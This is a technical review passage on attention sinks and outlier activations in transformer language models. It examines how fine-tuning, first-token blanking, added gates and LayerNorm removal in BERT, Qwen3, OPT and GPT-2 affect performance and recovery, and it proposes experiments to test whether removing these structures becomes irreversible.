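Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant by training it further on instructions and good replies. Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate before and after this training in four pairs of published models. The last column gives the change as an approximate number of heads.

| Model | Sink rate, pretrained | Sink rate, chat version | Change in sink heads |
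|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% | −94 of 1,024 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% | +4 of 1,024 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% | −12 of 1,600 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% | −2 of 1,024 |

The number of sink heads barely changed in the three LLaMA pairs. Mistral lost about 94, although nearly nine in ten of its heads are still sink heads. Mistral's drop could come from many small changes, because a head counts as lost even if its average attention to the first token only falls from 31% to 29%.

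Little in chat training pushes a model to remove a sink, because a sink adds almost nothing to the loss and fine-tuning usually needs only small changes to the weights. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, showed how small these changes can be in BERT-base. They fine-tuned it on eight language tasks but let each of its 12 layers change along only 32 fixed directions (64 for the largest task), which they had extracted from an earlier, unrestricted run. The average score was 81.2, compared with 82.1 for unrestricted fine-tuning and 69.8 with the layers frozen.

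In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff tracked outlier dimensions through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks with four random seeds per task, producing 20 copies of each model. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its variance across sentences was at least five times the average. GPT-2 had the same top three outliers before and after fine-tuning, and both GPT-2 and RoBERTa had dimensions that were outliers in all 20 copies.

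Rudman and colleagues conclude that outliers persist regardless of task or seed, but their results for Pythia are weaker. In the versions with 70 million and 160 million parameters, no coordinate counted as an outlier in more than 70% of the fine-tuned copies. Their test also selects coordinates whose values vary between sentences, so it could miss a massive activation, which stays nearly constant.

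Fine-tuning may even give an outlier a new function. In GPT-2, the outliers' variance grew during fine-tuning. A simple cutoff on the most variable coordinate then gave an average score of 79.7, compared with 81.9 for the whole model. The gap was much larger in BERT (69.4 compared with 83.6). If GPT-2 takes its answer from that coordinate, it may depend on the outlier more than it did before fine-tuning.

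However, a coordinate can contain the answer without being necessary to the model's performance. On one task, BERT's most variable coordinate did poorly on its own, while its fifth most variable did almost as well as the full model. Several coordinates evidently carried the same information. Ablating the outliers before and after fine-tuning, with random controls, would show whether fine-tuning had increased the dependence.

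### BERT relearns its tasks without its outliers

Kovaleva and colleagues removed coordinates 308 and 381 from BERT-base either before or after fine-tuning. The table gives the intact model's score on each task and the points lost, including the MNLI result mentioned earlier.

| Task | Intact score | Removed after fine-tuning | Removed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are) | 88.8 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
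| CoLA (judging grammar) | 56.8 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 84.1 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 92.5 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 90.6 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another) | 61.7 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 87.2 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

The average loss was 21.1 points when the removal came after fine-tuning and 1.6 when it came before, so fine-tuning repaired about 93% of the damage. Puccetti and colleagues describe this as recovery "without any negative effects", which slightly overstates the result because all eight scores stayed below the intact model's. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight would be losses about once in 256 tries.

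Results on single tasks are noisy, though. On RTE, removing 308 alone before fine-tuning cost 5.1 points, while removing 381 alone gained 4.0.

The recovery on STS-B also took only about 360 steps (four passes over about 5,700 training pairs in batches of 64). With Adam, the usual optimizer for BERT, a learning rate of 0.00005 can move a parameter by only about 0.02 in that time, whereas the normalization scales in a new BERT start at 1. BERT therefore can't have recovered on this task by growing the zeroed scales and biases back to an ordinary size.

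The tasks are a weak test of recovery because each requires only one judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, and even a BERT without pretraining can learn them fairly well. Removing the outliers also nearly doubled the loss on predicting masked words, but Kovaleva and colleagues did not retrain the damaged model on that task, so we don't know whether its general language ability would have recovered.

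### Blanking the first token in Qwen3

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar comparison for a modern pre-norm model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-4B, in which the massive activation arises in layer 7. From that layer on, the researchers set a chosen share of the coordinates in the first token's attention input to zero. At 100%, later tokens can still attend to the first token, but its key and value are both zero.

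They fine-tuned the model on instructions and tested it on five question-answering benchmarks. They blanked the token only after fine-tuning in one version and throughout in another.

| First token | MMLU | PIQA | ARC-C | MathQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 53.8 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 37.3 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Blanked after fine-tuning | 27.7 | 49.4 | 29.7 | 20.9 | 61.8 | 37.9 |
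| Blanked during and after | 52.4 | 77.2 | 85.1 | 34.5 | 62.1 | 62.2 |

Blanking the sink token after fine-tuning lowered four of the five scores to near chance. Fine-tuning with the token already blanked recovered about 92% of the lost points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can largely undo a current model's dependence on the contents of its sink token, at least on these tests. The comparison didn't test blanking a different token, but it seems unlikely that blanking one ordinary word would do this much damage.

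The benchmarks partly measure whether the model has learned to answer in the required format. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 17.7% on ARC-C, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was probably not using the required format, so some of the recovery may come from learning the format rather than regaining lost knowledge.

Mathematics recovered less well. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on grade-school maths problems with the token blank, it solved 14.6% of the test problems, compared with 20.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. On harder competition problems, its score fell from 5.9% to 1.5%. The actual damage may be smaller, because the test conditions differed from those in training. The token was blank in every layer from layer 7 on during training, but the researchers blanked it in only one layer for the maths tests.

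Partial blanking shows which coordinates the fine-tuned model uses. On ARC-C, zeroing only the 10% with the largest activations lowered the score to 29.1%, about the same as blanking the whole token. Zeroing a random 10% lowered it to 57.5%. But when Shi and colleagues instead chose coordinates by the size of their learned normalization scales, the model still scored 86.3% with 70% of the coordinates zeroed.

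They interpret this last method as a way to weaken the influence of the dominant coordinates. It may do so less than its description suggests. Outlier coordinates often have tiny normalization scales, so a rule that removes the largest scales would tend to leave the massive activation in place. That would explain why the method weakens the sink without eliminating it, and why the average score rises by at most half a point when they apply it after fine-tuning.

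### Gates need a gentle start

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates responding to the current hidden state remove most sinks with little downside when a model trains with them from the start. Adding gates to a pretrained model is harder. Shi and colleagues compared adding them during instruction fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method at a 10% share. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

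| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gates added | Partial blanking during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 78.5 |

The gated models scored lower on every benchmark. Shi and colleagues suggest that adding gates late disrupts what the model has already learned. They also argue that weakening a sink is better than removing it. The gate results can't support that second claim, because the paper reports no sink rate for the gated models. The scores may have dropped because the gates removed the sinks, or only because the gates disrupted the model in other ways.

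The gates' initial values could explain much of the harm, but the paper doesn't describe how the gates were initialized. A sigmoid gate with all its parameters at zero outputs 0.5, so inserting such gates halves what every head in every layer adds to the residual stream before the first training step.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, avoided this problem by doubling the gate's output, so the gates started near 1 and initially left the model almost unchanged. They added the gates to OPT-1.3B, a pretrained model from Meta, and trained it for 4,000 steps, or about 520 million tokens. They also penalized large outputs from the feed-forward blocks to shrink the outliers the model already had. The table shows the results alongside those for a pair of models of the same size that they trained from scratch. Perplexities are comparable only within each pair.

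| Training | Perplexity | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no gates | 29.46 | 79.3 | 2,086 |
| Fine-tuned with gates and penalty | 29.18 | 50.9 | 665 |
| From scratch, no gates | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 |
| From scratch with gates | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 |

Adding gates late did no harm here and slightly improved perplexity. But it lowered the largest activation by only 36%, compared with 84% for gates present from the start. The penalty may account for part of that 36%, since the model without gates had no penalty during training.

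The gates probably had little chance to close. Bondarenko and colleagues used the same low learning rate for the gates as for the rest of the model. It rose to 0.00001 over 400 steps and then fell to zero, so the learning rates of all 4,000 steps add up to 0.02. Adam can move each weight by roughly that much in total. In their standard design a gate reads 64 inputs from a model of this size. If those inputs are around 1 in magnitude, the gate's score can fall by at most about $65 \times 0.02 = 1.3$, counting the bias. The head's output would then shrink to

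$$2\,\sigma(-1.3) \approx 0.43$$

of its original size. A head that can only halve its output still needs its sink. A higher learning rate for the gates alone, or a longer run, would be a fairer test of whether they can take over.

Su and colleagues list lightweight adaptation of pretrained models as one of the open directions for research on sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues expect that many fixes applied after training will have to be specific to an architecture, because different architectures form their sinks through different circuits.

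### Taking normalization out of GPT-2

A related repair removes the normalization step on which massive activations act. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

LayerNorm calculates the standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for every token. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed number, averaged over a few texts. Each normalization then becomes a linear operation, so a huge coordinate can no longer shrink the others.

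The first token needed separate treatment because its standard deviation is far larger than that of other tokens. If it were 100, compared with 4 for an ordinary token, dividing both by 4 instead of by their own standard deviations would make the first token's input to the layers 25 times as large. Its value vector would grow by the same factor, but that vector has to stay small in a sink head. Heimersheim therefore gave the first token its own fixed scale and removed that exception last.

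Freezing every normalization step at once broke the model for good. The loss either stopped being a number or stayed above 20. In the most successful run, Heimersheim froze the steps one at a time over about 850 training steps:

1. the inputs to the feed-forward blocks;
2. the inputs from which attention computes queries and keys;
3. the inputs from which it computes values;
4. the final normalization before the output;
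5. the special scales for end-of-text tokens and then, at step 1,160, for the first token.

The final model was fine-tuned for 1,200 steps, or about 590 million tokens. Its loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same schedule. On the Pile, its loss was 2.900 and the ordinary model's was 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a gap of 0.05 is similar to the effect of shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

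Going slowly only partly explains the success. In another run, Heimersheim froze all the normalization inside the layers at once, at step 50, but kept the first token's special scale until step 200 and the final normalization until step 300. The model still worked, though its final loss was higher, at 3.130. Protecting a few sensitive parts may matter more than the number of stages. The runs don't show whether the first token's scale, the final normalization or both made the difference.

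The value inputs were more sensitive than the query and key inputs, and only they needed a special scale for end-of-text tokens. We would expect this if end-of-text tokens act as sinks. Enlarging a sink's key mostly strengthens attention that is already strong, but enlarging its value vector adds something unwanted to the output of every head that attends to it.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that Baroni and colleagues (2025) later also used fixed scales to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2, with only a small increase in loss. Its own method gradually turns down the normalization steps using a shared gate that falls from 1 to 0. Across four sizes of GPT-2, from Small to XL, this gave losses in the same range as Baroni and colleagues' models, although it kept the final normalization.

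### Whether the job disappears or moves

A small loss after repair doesn't show how the network compensated for the change. The table compares how much each change hurt performance and what may now perform the original structure's function.

| Change | Training | What it removed | What it cost | Where the job went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base: two outliers zeroed | Four passes through each task | Their parameters at the end of each layer | 0.7 to 2.9 points | Unknown, and the removal was incomplete |
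| Qwen3-4B: first token blanked | Instruction fine-tuning | The token's attention input from layer 7 on | 2.2 points on average | Probably moved |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B: gates added | Instruction fine-tuning | Unknown | 3.4 and 6.5 points on average | Unknown |
| OPT-1.3B: gates and penalty added | 520 million tokens | About a third of the largest activation | Nothing in perplexity | At most partly to the gates |
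| GPT-2: LayerNorm removed | 590 million tokens | Division by each token's own standard deviation | 0.03 to 0.05 in loss | Unknown |

The removal in BERT was incomplete. Each layer normalizes twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block, and Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier parameters only in the second step. The first step also has unusually large scales and biases at coordinates 308 and 381, and its biases can put a large constant value back into both coordinates just before the feed-forward block reads them. Fine-tuning may have taught BERT to make more use of these values. A stricter test would zero the parameters in both steps and hold them at zero during fine-tuning.

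In Qwen3, blanking the first token removed the old sink but left behind the materials for a new one. Qwen3 adds no bias to its keys or values, so an empty input gives a key and a value of exactly zero. Every query then scores the blank token at 0. Its weight in the softmax is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum covers all the other tokens and $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. If the other 63 tokens in the 64-token example also score 0, the head can't switch off. That is roughly the position of a model that loses its sink without warning. But if fine-tuning lowers the other scores to −8, the blank token gets 98% of the attention and adds nothing to the output.

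The blanked model can therefore turn attention off in the same way as designs that add the constant 1 to the softmax denominator. Fine-tuning only has to teach it to lower the other scores. If that happens, the network no longer depends on a massive activation but still depends on a sink. Researchers could check by hiding the blank token from attention. A second collapse would show that the network had come to rely on that token as its sink.

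The useful measurement for GPT-2 is the size of the first token's vector after fine-tuning. With a fixed scale, a massive activation no longer suppresses the token's other coordinates. It also no longer weakens the gradients that flow back through the token, which is its main role in the gradient-sink account. If either effect keeps the activation large, the activation should shrink as training continues. Training continued for forty steps after the first token's special scale was removed, which may be too few for the activation to shrink. Heimersheim has published the models, so others could train them for longer and measure whether it does.

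### Testing for a point of no return

After some point in pretraining, a network might no longer be able to learn to work without an attention sink or outlier dimension. To find such a point, researchers would have to remove the structure at several checkpoints, train each damaged copy further, and compare how much training each one needs to recover.

Puccetti and colleagues removed outliers from a series of BERT checkpoints, but only after fine-tuning them. Their results therefore show how the damage from removal changes during pretraining, but not how much of it fine-tuning can repair. Removing the outliers before fine-tuning the same checkpoints would test that. Repeating the test on Google's other four runs would show how much the result varies by chance.

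The fully trained BERT-base already recovers about 93% of its loss, which argues against a point of no return for tasks like these. A harder test would use the pretraining loss itself. Let $L_{\text{removed}}(t,n)$ be the loss of a copy that lost the structure at step $t$ and then trained on $n$ more tokens, and let $L_{\text{intact}}(t,n)$ be the loss of an undamaged copy with the same extra training. The cost of recovery is

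$$C(t) = \min\{\,n : L_{\text{removed}}(t,n) - L_{\text{intact}}(t,n) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest remaining gap that counts as recovered, such as 0.01. If $C$ grew from 100 million tokens at an early checkpoint to 2 billion at a late one, removal would be getting harder but would still be reversible. At a point of no return, the gap would level off above $\varepsilon$ however long the damaged copy trained.

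Differences in learning rate could easily make late checkpoints look harder to repair, even if the network could still adapt as well as before. The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, and under Adam a weight needs about ten times as many steps to move the same distance at a tenth of the rate. All the copies should therefore resume at the same learning rate. Each checkpoint also needs a control copy with a random part removed.

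The researchers would also have to hold the removed coordinates at zero, because training otherwise rebuilds them. They should try both sudden and gradual removal. When Heimersheim first froze every normalization step at once, the model seemed unable to recover, but a different schedule worked on the same pretrained model with only a small loss in performance.

Pythia 410M would be a good model for testing whether recovery depends on having other large coordinates that can take over. At step 16,000 it still had some that might have been able to replace its three carriers, but these had faded by the end of training. If recovery depends on them, it should take much more fine-tuning from the final checkpoint than from step 16,000. If it takes about the same amount, the network must be recovering in some other way.
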